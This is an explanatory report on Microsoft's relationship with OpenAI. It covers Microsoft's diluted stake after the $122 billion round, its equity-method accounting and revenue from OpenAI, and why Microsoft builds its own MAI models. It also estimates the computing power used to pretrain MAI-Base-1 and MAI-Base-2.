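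The $97 billion estimate probably overstates what Microsoft gave up, because it assumes the old payments would have continued until 2030. Under the October terms, they would have stopped once the panel verified AGI, which could have happened well before 2030. Microsoft exchanged a larger but uncertain income for a smaller one that depends only on OpenAI's sales. The loss of its exclusive licence is clearer, because Amazon can now offer customers the same OpenAI models that helped Azure grow.

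## How much of OpenAI does Microsoft own after the $122 billion fundraising?

Microsoft owned about 25 percent of OpenAI on 30 June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators. The terms of the fundraising imply about 23 percent, and the reported figure is probably higher because OpenAI had not yet issued all the new shares. At the price the new investors agreed to pay, Microsoft's holding was worth roughly $197 billion. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about twice the $11.9 billion it has invested in the company since 2019.

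### From 32.5 percent to 27 percent

Microsoft stated its stake in October 2025 on an as-converted diluted basis, which treats shares promised to employees, and shares that some owners will receive when their securities convert, as if OpenAI had already issued them. If a company has issued 80 shares and owes another 20 to employees and holders of convertible securities, an owner with 20 shares holds 25 percent of the issued shares but only 20 percent on an as-converted diluted basis.

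Microsoft first published its percentage stake in OpenAI on 28 October 2025, the day it announced the new contract between the companies. According to the statement, quoted in *Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2025), Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. After those rounds and the recapitalisation, which turned OpenAI's commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, it held roughly 27 percent. Giving other shareholders about 17 percent of the enlarged company would reduce a stake by that much.

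Microsoft valued its 27 percent stake at about $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI as a whole was worth $500 billion. The stake was worth more than 11 times the $11.6 billion Microsoft had paid by then, which is the baseline Usvyatsky and McKenna recommend.

### The $122 billion round

OpenAI announced on 31 March 2026 that it had closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion in the deal that led to the April contract changes, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. OpenAI said Microsoft also took part but did not give an amount.

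Microsoft must have contributed only a tiny share of the $122 billion round. Its total payments to OpenAI rose from $11.6 billion in September 2025 to $11.8 billion in March 2026 and $11.9 billion in June, while its total commitment stayed at $13 billion. Even if the whole increase of about $300 million had gone into the round, it would have bought less than 0.04 percent of OpenAI.

The valuation of $852 billion includes the new money, so the investors valued the existing company at $730 billion. Their $122 billion therefore buys 122/852, or 14.3 percent, of the enlarged company. The earlier owners keep the other 85.7 percent between them, and each of their stakes shrinks in the same proportion:

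27 percent × 730/852 = 23.1 percent

The fundraising reduced Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI but not the value of its stake. The stake was worth $197 billion both before the new money arrived, at 27 percent of $730 billion, and afterwards, at 23.1 percent of $852 billion. Microsoft has the same number of shares at the same price, in a company that now has more shares and more cash. Its stake has gained value since October because the investors valued the existing company at $730 billion, up from $500 billion.

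### Why the filings give 27 percent and then 25

Microsoft's reported stake fell more slowly than this arithmetic suggests. Its quarterly report for 31 March 2026 still put the stake at "approximately 27 percent". News reports in May cited court filings that put it at 26.79 percent, which rounds to the same figure. Both figures probably describe the stake before the new shares were issued. The round closed on the last day of the quarter, so OpenAI may have issued few of the shares by then.

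The 25 percent in the annual report is harder to explain. Microsoft did not get back up from 23.1 percent by buying shares, because that would have cost about $16 billion at the round's price, and it paid OpenAI only about $100 million between March and June.

More likely, the investors pay in stages and receive shares as they pay. If OpenAI had issued shares for everything except Amazon's conditional $35 billion, Microsoft would have held 24.1 percent. If other investors also had payments left, and OpenAI had issued shares for about $58 billion in total, Microsoft's stake would have been 25 percent. It would then fall towards 23 percent as the rest of the money came in.

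Microsoft may also have changed how it calculates its stake. In October 2025 it gave the figure on an "as-converted diluted" basis that included employees, but the annual report uses only the term "as-converted". If the newer figure leaves out some shares OpenAI has promised to staff, it will be higher than a fully diluted one. The annual report attributes the year's decline to the recapitalisation and "other funding activity", but does not separately explain the change from 27 to 25 percent.

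Accounting delays are a weaker explanation. Microsoft may record the results of companies such as OpenAI up to three months late, but it says it records the effect of important events in the period when they happen.

Neither Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, the earnings release for the quarter that ended in September 2026, nor Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) gives a newer percentage, so Microsoft's exact stake at the end of September is uncertain. It was probably between 23 and 25 percent, unless OpenAI sold more shares after the $122 billion round.

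The value of Microsoft's stake is easier to estimate than the percentage, because it does not depend on how many of the new shares OpenAI has issued. If the stake is falling to 23 percent, the lower figure of $197 billion is the better estimate. The higher figure of $213 billion, which is 25 percent of the $852 billion valuation, would then be too high, because the valuation includes new shares that the 25 percent does not account for.

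Microsoft might not be able to sell its shares for that much. Amazon also got a cloud partnership when it invested, and may have paid more per share to get it. Selling a quarter of OpenAI quickly would also lower the price. A stock market listing would be a better test of what the shares are worth, but in spring 2026 PitchBook's analysts thought mid-to-late 2027 was a realistic date for one, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI*.

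### Why a smaller stake can produce a profit

Most of the $197 billion does not appear in Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft reported that its balance sheet on 30 June 2026 carried its equity-method investments, including OpenAI, at a combined $12.0 billion.

Companies generally use the equity method when they have significant influence over another company but do not control it. The investor first records what it paid, then adds its share of the other company's profits and subtracts its share of the losses. If it pays $100 million for 30 percent of a company that then loses $50 million, it reports a loss of $15 million and lowers the recorded value of its investment to $85 million, even if another investor would buy the shares for $500 million.

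Microsoft uses a variant called hypothetical liquidation at book value, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage stake. Each quarter, it calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) at the values in its accounts. The change since the previous quarter is Microsoft's profit or loss on its OpenAI investment.

The order in which owners are paid can therefore matter more than their percentages. If a company has net assets of $20 billion and an investor has the right to the first $12 billion, a $5 billion loss leaves $15 billion, which still covers the investor's claim. The investor reports no loss, whatever its percentage. Microsoft does not describe its own priority among OpenAI's owners in its annual report. Estimating OpenAI's losses by dividing Microsoft's reported loss by 27 percent assumes that the two companies'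 results move in proportion, which may not be true.

When a company sells new shares, an existing owner can record a gain even though its percentage falls. Suppose a company has net assets of $10 billion, and an owner with 30 percent carries its stake at $3 billion. New investors then pay the company $20 billion for a 10 percent stake. The owner's share drops to 27 percent, but the company's net assets rise to $30 billion, so the stake is now carried at $8.1 billion. The owner records a dilution gain of $5.1 billion without selling a share or receiving any cash. This happens because the new investors paid far more per share than the company's existing net assets per share.

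Microsoft recorded a gain of this kind in the quarter that ended in December 2025, when its OpenAI investment added $7.6 billion to net income after tax. Microsoft (2026) reported that net income rose 60 percent from a year earlier, or 23 percent without OpenAI. The effect has since been small:

| Quarter ending | Effect of the OpenAI investment on Microsoft's profit |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $3.1 billion loss after tax |
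| December 2025 | $7.6 billion gain after tax |
| March 2026 | $19 million loss before tax |
| June 2026 | About $0.5 billion gain after tax |
| September 2026 | $207 million gain after tax |

The June figure is the difference between Microsoft's reported net income of $35.8 billion and the $35.3 billion it would have earned without OpenAI. It excludes a separate gain on Microsoft's investment in Anthropic.

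Microsoft reports only the net effect of its OpenAI stake, so a gain of $207 million does not mean that OpenAI made a profit. The figure could include a large share of OpenAI's losses, offset by further dilution gains as new money came in. Over three fiscal years, the gains and losses have almost cancelled out. Before tax, Microsoft lost $1.5 billion on OpenAI in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025, then gained $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026.

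om.co describes the process differently, saying that Microsoft marks its stake up to OpenAI's latest valuation and books the increase as income. If that were so, the balance sheet would show something near $197 billion instead of at most $12.0 billion. The article also warns that the gains would reverse if OpenAI sold shares at a flat or lower price. In the simple example above, the owner would still record a gain if the newcomers paid half as much per share. It would record a loss only if they paid less than the net assets behind each share. A lower price would, however, immediately reduce what Microsoft could get for its holding.

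### What OpenAI buys from Microsoft

Trade with OpenAI affects Microsoft's results much more regularly than the stake does. The $24.1 billion of revenue Microsoft earned from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 includes revenue-share payments and OpenAI's purchases, chiefly of cloud computing. Microsoft disclosed the total because its equity-method stake makes OpenAI a related party under US accounting rules. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, equal to about a quarter of that revenue.

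OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft rose from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026 to $10 billion in the September 2026 quarter, an increase of about two-thirds. Bishop reported that the $10 billion was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. No customer accounted for more than 10 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the nine months to March, but by September OpenAI accounted for about 11 percent.

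OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI business is far larger. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports that figure from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. In April 2026 Nadella told investors that annualized AI revenue had passed $37 billion, according to Microsoft's record of the call. The $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 65 percent of that, which roughly supports the 70 percent figure, although it compares a full year's sales with an annualized rate from one point in that year.

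om.co reached a similar result by starting with Copilot. It took a reported 20 million business subscriptions at the standard price of $30 a month, which would bring in about $7 billion a year, and added up to $2 billion for GitHub Copilot and related tools. Even with a generous allowance, Copilot came to no more than about a quarter of the AI business. The rest was Azure, and the article's author thought OpenAI was the largest customer there. By September, OpenAI's purchases alone were running at $40 billion a year, more than the whole AI business had been in April.

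Microsoft's profit on these sales is unclear because the annual report's note on OpenAI gives revenue but no profit margin. Microsoft spends almost nothing to collect the revenue share, but renting out AI computers requires expensive chips, buildings and electricity. om.co cites reports that OpenAI pays less than other customers. If so, Microsoft would keep less of each dollar OpenAI spends on Azure than it keeps from other customers.

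### Earning money from a competitor

Microsoft recovers some of the money it loses when a Copilot customer switches to ChatGPT. If a business cancels a $30 Copilot subscription and spends the $30 on ChatGPT instead, OpenAI owes Microsoft $6 under the revenue share, unless it has reached the cap. OpenAI also has to pay for the computing, and if it uses Azure, part of the remaining $24 goes to Microsoft too. Microsoft no longer has to pay to run Copilot for that customer, and it benefits from OpenAI's growth because it owns about a quarter of the company. If the customer had switched to Google's Gemini, Microsoft would have received no such payments and would have had no comparable stake in the business that gained the customer.

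Microsoft therefore has good reason to want OpenAI to succeed, even while Suleyman's team tries to match OpenAI's models. The arrangement also helps explain why Microsoft could accept a smaller percentage, since money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank helps OpenAI pay for the Azure services it has promised to buy.

Critics see the same arrangement as circular. An article on om.co argues that Microsoft invests cash in OpenAI and gets it back as cloud revenue, and compares this with Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent money to new telephone companies in the late 1990s so that they could buy its products. Lucent's sales looked excellent until those customers ran out of money, and its shares fell from $84 to less than $1. The article concedes that Microsoft, unlike Lucent, holds shares in its customer and has not lent it the money.

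The criticism that Microsoft funds OpenAI only to get the money back as revenue fits the early years of the partnership better than 2026. Microsoft put only about $300 million into OpenAI between September 2025 and June 2026, a small fraction of what OpenAI spent with Microsoft. Most of what OpenAI now pays Microsoft must come from other investors, lenders and OpenAI's customers.

Lucent's other problem, customers who could not pay, is a more serious concern. According to om.co, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes calculated in spring 2026 that OpenAI had promised to spend more than $1.15 trillion on infrastructure from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. That was about 46 times OpenAI's annual revenue, which was then running at about $25 billion.

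If OpenAI could not meet those commitments, Microsoft would lose revenue while its OpenAI shares lost value. Its accounts would show only part of the loss on the investment. At the end of June, Microsoft could have written off at most $12.0 billion on the shares, whatever their market value, and another $6.0 billion in unpaid bills. It would also have had to find other customers for the data centres it was building to serve OpenAI.

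## Why build its own models when it can use OpenAI's until 2032?

Microsoft wants its own models so that it can manage without OpenAI when the licence ends and spend less on running its AI features in the meantime. Its executives also argue that OpenAI has become a competitor, that a model works better when its designers know which chips and software it will run on, and that business customers care where training data came from. Microsoft still buys models, and it agreed to invest in Anthropic less than two weeks after Suleyman announced the superintelligence team.

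### Preparing for the end of the licence

Suleyman told Decoder in June 2026 that Microsoft could not remain "structurally dependent on a third party" for superintelligence, which he expects to be the most valuable technology of all time. He was talking about the next five to ten years, and Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models runs out in 2032.

Suleyman thought Microsoft would probably need another two or three years to become one of the great AI laboratories. If it had waited until the start of 2030, a three-year effort would have ended just as the licence did, leaving no time to recover from a failed training run. A usable model of its own, even one slightly worse than OpenAI's, would also help Microsoft negotiate a new licence, because the company could turn down a bad price.

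Suleyman also mentioned OpenAI's "board issue", referring to November 2023, when the company's directors dismissed Altman, who returned within days. At one point in the interview he said this had triggered Microsoft's change of course, and at another that the change had begun well before. Either way, a crisis at a single supplier had put most of Microsoft's AI products at risk.

### What each prompt costs

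An extra calculation in an ordinary copy of Excel costs Microsoft nothing, because the customer's computer does the work. When the customer asks Copilot a question, chips in a data centre have to process every token, which costs money. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, two memos to staff from March 2026, Nadella and Suleyman both gave lower "COGS" (cost of goods sold, or what a company spends to deliver its products and services) as a reason to build models.

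The OpenAI licence lets Microsoft use the models, but Microsoft still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run them. When it uses Claude, it also pays Anthropic. Suleyman said in June that the goal was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" those payments, according to Shopifreaks' *Microsoft starts replacing OpenAI and Anthropic models with its own MAI models* (2026).

The savings come mostly from using small models for narrow jobs, such as totaling sales by region in Excel. MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model Microsoft released in June, has 5 billion active parameters, so it does about a seventh as much arithmetic per token as MAI-Thinking-1. Suleyman wrote that month that an MAI model tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times more efficient. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that by late July the Excel model matched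 the newer GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks". Microsoft made both comparisons itself. Customers with unusual requests may still need the larger model.

Microsoft has begun to switch from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own MAI models. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, cites a Bloomberg source who said that MAI models had taken over "tens of thousands of prompts" in programs such as Excel and Outlook. That is a weekly figure, according to The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, and Copilot handles many millions of prompts a week. Besides considering cost, Microsoft made the change where it helped with data residency (rules about the country in which a customer's data must stay), according to The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026).

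At that volume the savings were tiny. Even if each prompt had cost a dollar less, Microsoft would have saved only $2.6 million a year on 50,000 prompts a week. Saving money is a believable motive because Copilot is so large, but in July 2026 nearly all the savings were still to come.

### A supplier that became a competitor

OpenAI began as a supplier to Microsoft, but Suleyman told Decoder that it then saw the chance to go "full stack", or work at every level of the business. It sold ChatGPT to consumers and companies, and started work on its own data centres and chip. Microsoft's main supplier was now also competing with Copilot for business customers.

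Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models also ended in April 2026. Microsoft could have kept its own models exclusive, but Suleyman announced in June that developers would also get them through other companies' services (OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten). Microsoft seems to expect its advantage to come from how well the models work inside its products.

Suleyman also complained that OpenAI's research has to serve consumers, businesses and its own scientific ambitions, while Microsoft cares most about office work and programming. He said 493 of the 500 largest companies kept most of their data on Microsoft's systems. A lab inside Microsoft can put those companies first.

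### Fitting models to chips, software and customers

An engineer who knows which chip a model will run on can size and arrange its layers to suit that chip. Suleyman credits this approach with a 1.4-fold gain in performance per watt for MAI-Thinking-1 on Maia 200, Microsoft's own AI chip. Microsoft has the right to run OpenAI's models, but OpenAI designs them.

The same reasoning applies to the software around a model, which developers call a harness. A harness gives the model access to files and tools and returns the results. If a programmer asks for a bug fix, the model might open three files, change a line, run the tests, and try again when one fails. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft collects such sequences from real use and trains its models on them, so that they learn which tools GitHub Copilot offers. This work can carry over to other products. Microsoft AI says the Excel model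 started as a version of MAI-Code-1-Flash that had already been post-trained in GitHub Copilot.

This is a weaker reason to train models from scratch, because the licence already lets Microsoft fine-tune OpenAI's, but it is stronger when customers want to own the tuned model. Under Frontier Tuning, a company can train an MAI model on records of its staff's work and keep the tuned version. Ali Farhadi, who heads the superintelligence team inside Suleyman's division, told GeekWire in August 2026 that companies used to think of their data as their intellectual property, but "IP is also how you work". The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, will own the medical model it is developing with Microsoft.

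Microsoft also promises businesses that it knows where its training data came from. Suleyman called the datasets "clean and appropriately licensed" and said Microsoft did not distil other laboratories' models. This was a change from Phi and MAI-DS-R1, which both depended on other companies' models.

Customers have Microsoft's word that it did not distill this model from another company's, but not that every writer whose work it used agreed. When the host of Decoder asked whether Microsoft had paid for all its data, Suleyman said that a lot of it came "from the open web in the normal way". He said careful curation meant filtering the data for quality and security, checking what open-source datasets depended on, and avoiding material connected with Chinese models. The owner of a publicly available page has not necessarily licensed it for training, and Suleyman acknowledged that the courts are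 still dealing with that dispute.

### Why Suleyman gave up Copilot

The March 2026 memos also announced the reorganisation that took Suleyman off Copilot. Microsoft had been running one Copilot for consumers and another for businesses, and Nadella wanted to turn "a collection of great products" into a single system. Andreou would run it and report directly to Nadella. Nadella wrote that progress on models was "more critical than ever" to Microsoft's success over the next decade, and that he and Suleyman had been working on the plan for some time.

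Suleyman presented the change as one he had wanted. He wrote that it would let him "focus all my energy" on superintelligence and deliver world-class models over the next five years, until 2031, the year before the licence ends. He stayed involved in Copilot as a member of its new leadership team, and Andreou kept a secondary reporting line to him.

The press reported poor Copilot sales, which neither memo mentioned. Only about 3 percent of Microsoft 365's business subscribers were paying for Copilot three years after its commercial launch, according to Law (2026), in *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption and Accelerate Agentic AI*. Panda (2026), in *Microsoft reshuffles AI leadership, brings new head of Copilot*, attributes the merger of the teams to slower-than-expected adoption. Reuters reports in *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence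 push* (2026) that Microsoft is rushing to improve the assistant and get more people to use it. Fortune (2026) adds that Microsoft at one point offered more than a dozen versions of Copilot, which confused customers.

Disappointing sales are a good explanation for combining the Copilot teams under one person, but they explain less about Suleyman's move, because the 3 percent figure refers to the business product and he had been running the consumer one. A year earlier, Microsoft had also decided to pay for frontier models, and the October contract had since removed the main obstacle. Suleyman would probably have needed to spend more time on models even if Copilot had been a clear success, though Nadella might then have been slower to replace him.

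### Buying from Anthropic as well

On 18 November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure and might contract for more, up to one gigawatt. Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. If Microsoft invests the full amount, Anthropic's $30 billion commitment to Azure will be six times Microsoft's investment.

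The deal also gave Microsoft customers who build applications on Foundry, its developer service, access to three Claude models, and Microsoft promised to keep Claude in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio. Nadella described this as offering "model choice" and said OpenAI remained a "critical partnership", according to Technology Record's *Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic reveal major AI partnerships*. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) took the deal as a sign of how closely AI developers and cloud companies now depend on each other, even when they compete.

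Earlier that month Suleyman had told Fortune that Microsoft was in a "best-of-both environment", free to pursue superintelligence and still able to work with OpenAI. Microsoft kept buying models from other companies in 2026. Two days after the Bloomberg report on Excel and Outlook, it told customers that it was adding models run by OpenAI itself, including GPT-5.6, to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) explains that these would switch on automatically on 24 July unless a customer's administrators objected. In November, Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint still let customers choose between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

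In December 2025, Microsoft gave thousands of its employees access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but about six months later it began withdrawing that access. The Decoder, citing The Verge, reports that the cancellations affected the division responsible for Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and Surface, and that staff were to move to Microsoft's GitHub Copilot CLI by late June. The official reason was to consolidate on one tool. Unnamed sources pointed to savings before Microsoft's financial year closed at the end of June.

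Cost and the need for training data are both plausible reasons for the cancellations. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) treats them as a sign of how expensive AI has become for employers. But Microsoft also needed its programmers to produce the records it trains on by using its own tool, GitHub Copilot CLI, which still lacked some of Claude Code's features. Semafor's sources gave both motives and said the decision had annoyed some employees, who saw it as cost-cutting.

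### The case against

Microsoft could be paying twice for the same thing, since it has already backed OpenAI and Anthropic and can sell both companies' models. Suleyman told Decoder that Microsoft's own laboratory was "a significant investment", but that savings from designing chips and models together would justify it. He gave no amounts, so nobody outside Microsoft can check that claim. Most of the cost of training a model comes before anyone uses it, while the savings build up with each prompt, so the investment can pay off only if MAI models take over far more of Copilot's work than they had by July.

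Farhadi, a University of Washington professor who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, says Microsoft is not trying to duplicate what OpenAI makes. He told GeekWire that companies would now compete on cost, reliability, specialisation and the ability to serve huge numbers of customers. If a specialised model does a job equally well for a fraction of the cost, he said, choosing it is "just a no-brainer". That is a good case for the Excel model, but it does not by itself justify building a large general model. Microsoft does need a model to specialise, though, and a better starting model should produce better specialised ones.

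Suleyman's idea of self-sufficiency is that Microsoft should be able to build every part itself but still buy whatever is better. When the Decoder host asked whether Microsoft now felt free to be on its own, he replied, "Definitely not," and said OpenAI's models were "powering the majority of what we do". By December he was saying that the company did not need to chase the absolute frontier because customers could already get the best models through Microsoft, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *不追求最前沿！微软AI负责人：落后顶尖模型三个月是刻意为之* (2026). This makes the spending easier to defend, since Microsoft can let others pay for the most expensive research. But it weakens independence as a reason to build its own models, because if Microsoft relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for the best ones, it will still need them after 2032.

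Critics have also told Suleyman that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are too far ahead to catch. He answered in Semafor that Microsoft had the resources to catch up, and that leaders change. He noted that OpenAI did not exist until 2015, and said that Google as an organisation did not pay serious attention to AI until about 2020. He also estimated that the world was "less than 1% globally penetrated" by coding and reasoning models. These arguments are better evidence that Microsoft can sell models than that it can catch up in research. Microsoft has time to sell its models while many customers are still to be won, but the leaders have just as much time to improve theirs. OpenAI also started when the field was small, and did not have to overtake several companies already training models at enormous expense.

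The harshest criticism is that "superintelligence" is a grand name for cost-cutting. Some evidence supports this. Nadella's memo listed lower running costs among the purposes of the superintelligence mission, and the first visible results were cheaper models for spreadsheets and code. GeekWire concluded that the team's success had nothing to do with AGI. Asked about the term, Farhadi said, "I don't understand what that means."

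Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist, made a related criticism in December, after Suleyman said Microsoft was deliberately staying a few months behind. Guo told 陆 (2026), in *微软放弃模型竞速，高管称“追求前沿模型能力需付出极高代价*, that the concern about cost was real but that Microsoft had done a good deal to present it as strategy. He warned that if the gap became permanent, Microsoft's engineers could fall behind in pretraining and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and find it much harder to catch up later.

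But saving money is probably not Microsoft's only aim, because it had cheaper options. For an inexpensive Excel model, it could have distilled one of OpenAI's models or retrained a free one, as it did with DeepSeek's. Suleyman told Decoder that he rejected distillation because a model that learns from another may never surpass it, not for legal reasons. He also wanted a team that could do every stage of the work itself. Both are reasons to spend more now in the hope of leading later.

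## How much computing power does Microsoft have for training?

In August and September 2026, Microsoft pretrained its largest model so far, MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. That was about twice as many chips as it had used for its previous base model, but a tiny part of the computing power it owns. The run probably took about as much computation as training OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Suleyman has told his staff that OpenAI used four times as much computation as Microsoft for the model behind GPT-5.6.

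### Why Microsoft cannot train on everything it owns

Companies usually give the size of data centres in gigawatts of electrical power. Nadella told investors in January 2026 that Microsoft had added nearly one gigawatt in the previous quarter, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. That figure covers every kind of computing, including email, online games and the software that Azure customers run.

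Microsoft has committed much of its AI chip capacity to customers. It has to supply the computing power it has sold to OpenAI and Anthropic even when its own researchers are short of chips. It also needs chips to answer Copilot users' questions. Suleyman's team trains its models on separate clusters, which are groups of chips connected closely enough to work on one model.

The connections between chips matter because pretraining spreads each step over the whole cluster. Each chip calculates adjustments to the model from its own share of the text, and the chips combine their results before the next step. One slow connection can delay thousands of chips, so Microsoft cannot easily build a cluster from idle chips in different cities. Microsoft AI pretrained MAI-Base-1, the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, at a single site. Its researchers also had older Nvidia H100 chips and newer GB300 chips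 for development and testing.

By a rough estimate, these clusters are small compared with Microsoft's total capacity. Nvidia puts 72 GB200 chips in a rack, which draws about 120 kilowatts. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft used 64 chips in each rack and kept the other eight as spares. If it did the same for MAI-Base-2, it needed 250 racks and about 30 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is about 3 percent of the gigawatt that Microsoft added in a single quarter.

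### The clusters behind the MAI models

Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 H100 chips. Dataconomy's *microsoft trained mai 1 on 15000 nvidia h100 gpus* (2025) says Microsoft also used a cluster of GB200 chips, but other accounts mention only the H100s. Microsoft never published the model's number of parameters or training tokens, as Systems Analysis Wiki notes, so outsiders cannot calculate how much computation the training took.

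Microsoft then moved to GB200 chips, using 4,096 at first and later 8,192. It pretrained MAI-Base-1 on the larger cluster. On 15 October 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) announced that it had finished pretraining MAI-Base-2, for which it had doubled the cluster again.

MAI-Base-1 used little more than half as many chips as MAI-1-preview, but its cluster was nearly 40 percent faster on paper. Each GB200 used for MAI-Base-1 can do up to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, compared with about 1 × 10¹⁵ for each H100 used for MAI-1-preview.

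| Model | Chips | Maximum speed (operations per second) | Pretraining time | Chip-hours | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview | About 15,000 H100 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |
| MAI-Base-1 | 8,192 GB200 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | About 21 days | 4.2 million, of which 3.8 million productive | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| MAI-Base-2 | 16,000 GB200 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 38 days | 14.6 million | About 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

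The chip-hours and total FLOP in this table are estimates. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 16,000 chips running for 38 days, or 912 hours, use 14.6 million chip-hours. Microsoft did not state how long it took to pretrain MAI-Base-1, but it lost 51 hours, or 10 percent of the total, so the run must have lasted about 510 hours.

The total for MAI-Base-1 comes from the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. The model has 35 billion active parameters, and the main stage of pretraining covered 30 trillion tokens:

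6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Microsoft then trained it on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more science, mathematics and code, which would raise the total to about 7 × 10²⁴.

Hardware figures provide a check on this estimate. Microsoft reports that its chips did useful work at about 20 percent of their maximum speed. At that rate, 8,192 chips would do 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations over 459 productive hours. The two estimates differ by less than 10 percent, which is good agreement for this kind of calculation.

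The figure for MAI-Base-2 is less certain. The model has 80 billion active parameters, so a total of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations corresponds to training on about 50 trillion tokens. An estimate based on the hardware gives the same total if the chips were as productive as they were for MAI-Base-1. They may have been more productive because, according to Le Monde Informatique, Microsoft raised the share of the chips' capacity that it could use in the model's mixture-of-experts layers from 24 to 35 percent. If the whole run had improved in the same proportion, the chips could have done about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 38 days.

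By these estimates, Microsoft did roughly four times as much computation for MAI-Base-2 as for MAI-Base-1. About half of the increase came from having twice as many chips, and most of the rest came from running them for longer. Microsoft can train for longer again without building much more, but only up to a point, because a model that takes a year to train is likely to be out of date when it is finished.

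### Where the lost time goes

In a cluster of thousands of chips, some part fails regularly, so Microsoft frequently saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint. If a chip fails 29 minutes after the last checkpoint, the whole cluster has to repeat those 29 minutes of work. With 8,192 chips, that wastes nearly 4,000 chip-hours.

Microsoft AI measures such losses by comparing the time a run takes with the time it would have taken if nothing had gone wrong. For MAI-Base-1, the problem-free time was 90 percent of the actual time. Training was stopped for 14 of the 51 lost hours, and repeating work after failures took another 6.5. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from periods when the chips ran more slowly than usual because of checkpointing, network faults, memory shortages or faulty hardware. Smaller problems accounted for the other 12.5 hours.

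Microsoft tests new and repaired machines before using them in a training run. It tests each machine alone, then the links within a rack and, in some cases, the links between racks. It left several racks out of large runs because they had too few healthy machines. A cluster can therefore provide less computing power than expected from the number of chips delivered.

The 90 percent figure measures how well the run kept to its normal pace, while the 20 percent in the FLOP estimate measures how fast that pace was compared with the chips' theoretical limit. The pace was well below the limit partly because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Microsoft also accepted some slowness so that any two runs with the same settings and hardware would produce exactly the same model. This makes faults easier to find, but it rules out some of the fastest ways of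 adding up results.

Better software can therefore substitute for extra chips. When Microsoft first ran an enlarged version of the model on 8,192 chips, the chips reached only 16 percent of their maximum speed. Faster code raised this to 20 percent, equivalent to adding about 2,000 chips.

### How the runs compare with rivals'

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually publish how much computing power they use, so comparisons depend on estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the estimate for MAI-Base-2. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, some 20 times as much. The Grok 4 figure includes a lot of reinforcement learning, while the MAI-Base-2 figure covers only pretraining, so the gap in pretraining is smaller.

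The best clue to how much computing power OpenAI used for a current model comes from Suleyman. He told a staff meeting on 15 October that Microsoft had trained MAI-Base-2 with a quarter of what OpenAI had used for its equivalent, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which cites Business Insider. If he was counting operations, OpenAI used about 10²⁶.

Suleyman is unusually well placed to know OpenAI's figure, since Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology and has long supplied its computers. But he was praising his own team's efficiency, and a larger figure for OpenAI made that team look better. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that the comparison rests on reported remarks and private tests.

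Suleyman meant the comparison as a boast, but it also shows how much smaller Microsoft's run was. To do as much arithmetic as OpenAI, Microsoft would have had to run the same 16,000 chips for about 150 days, or use 64,000 chips for 38 days. In April he had expected Microsoft to have the computing power for the very largest models later in the year. The new cluster brought the company much closer, but judging by his account of OpenAI's run, Microsoft had not reached the largest scale by September.

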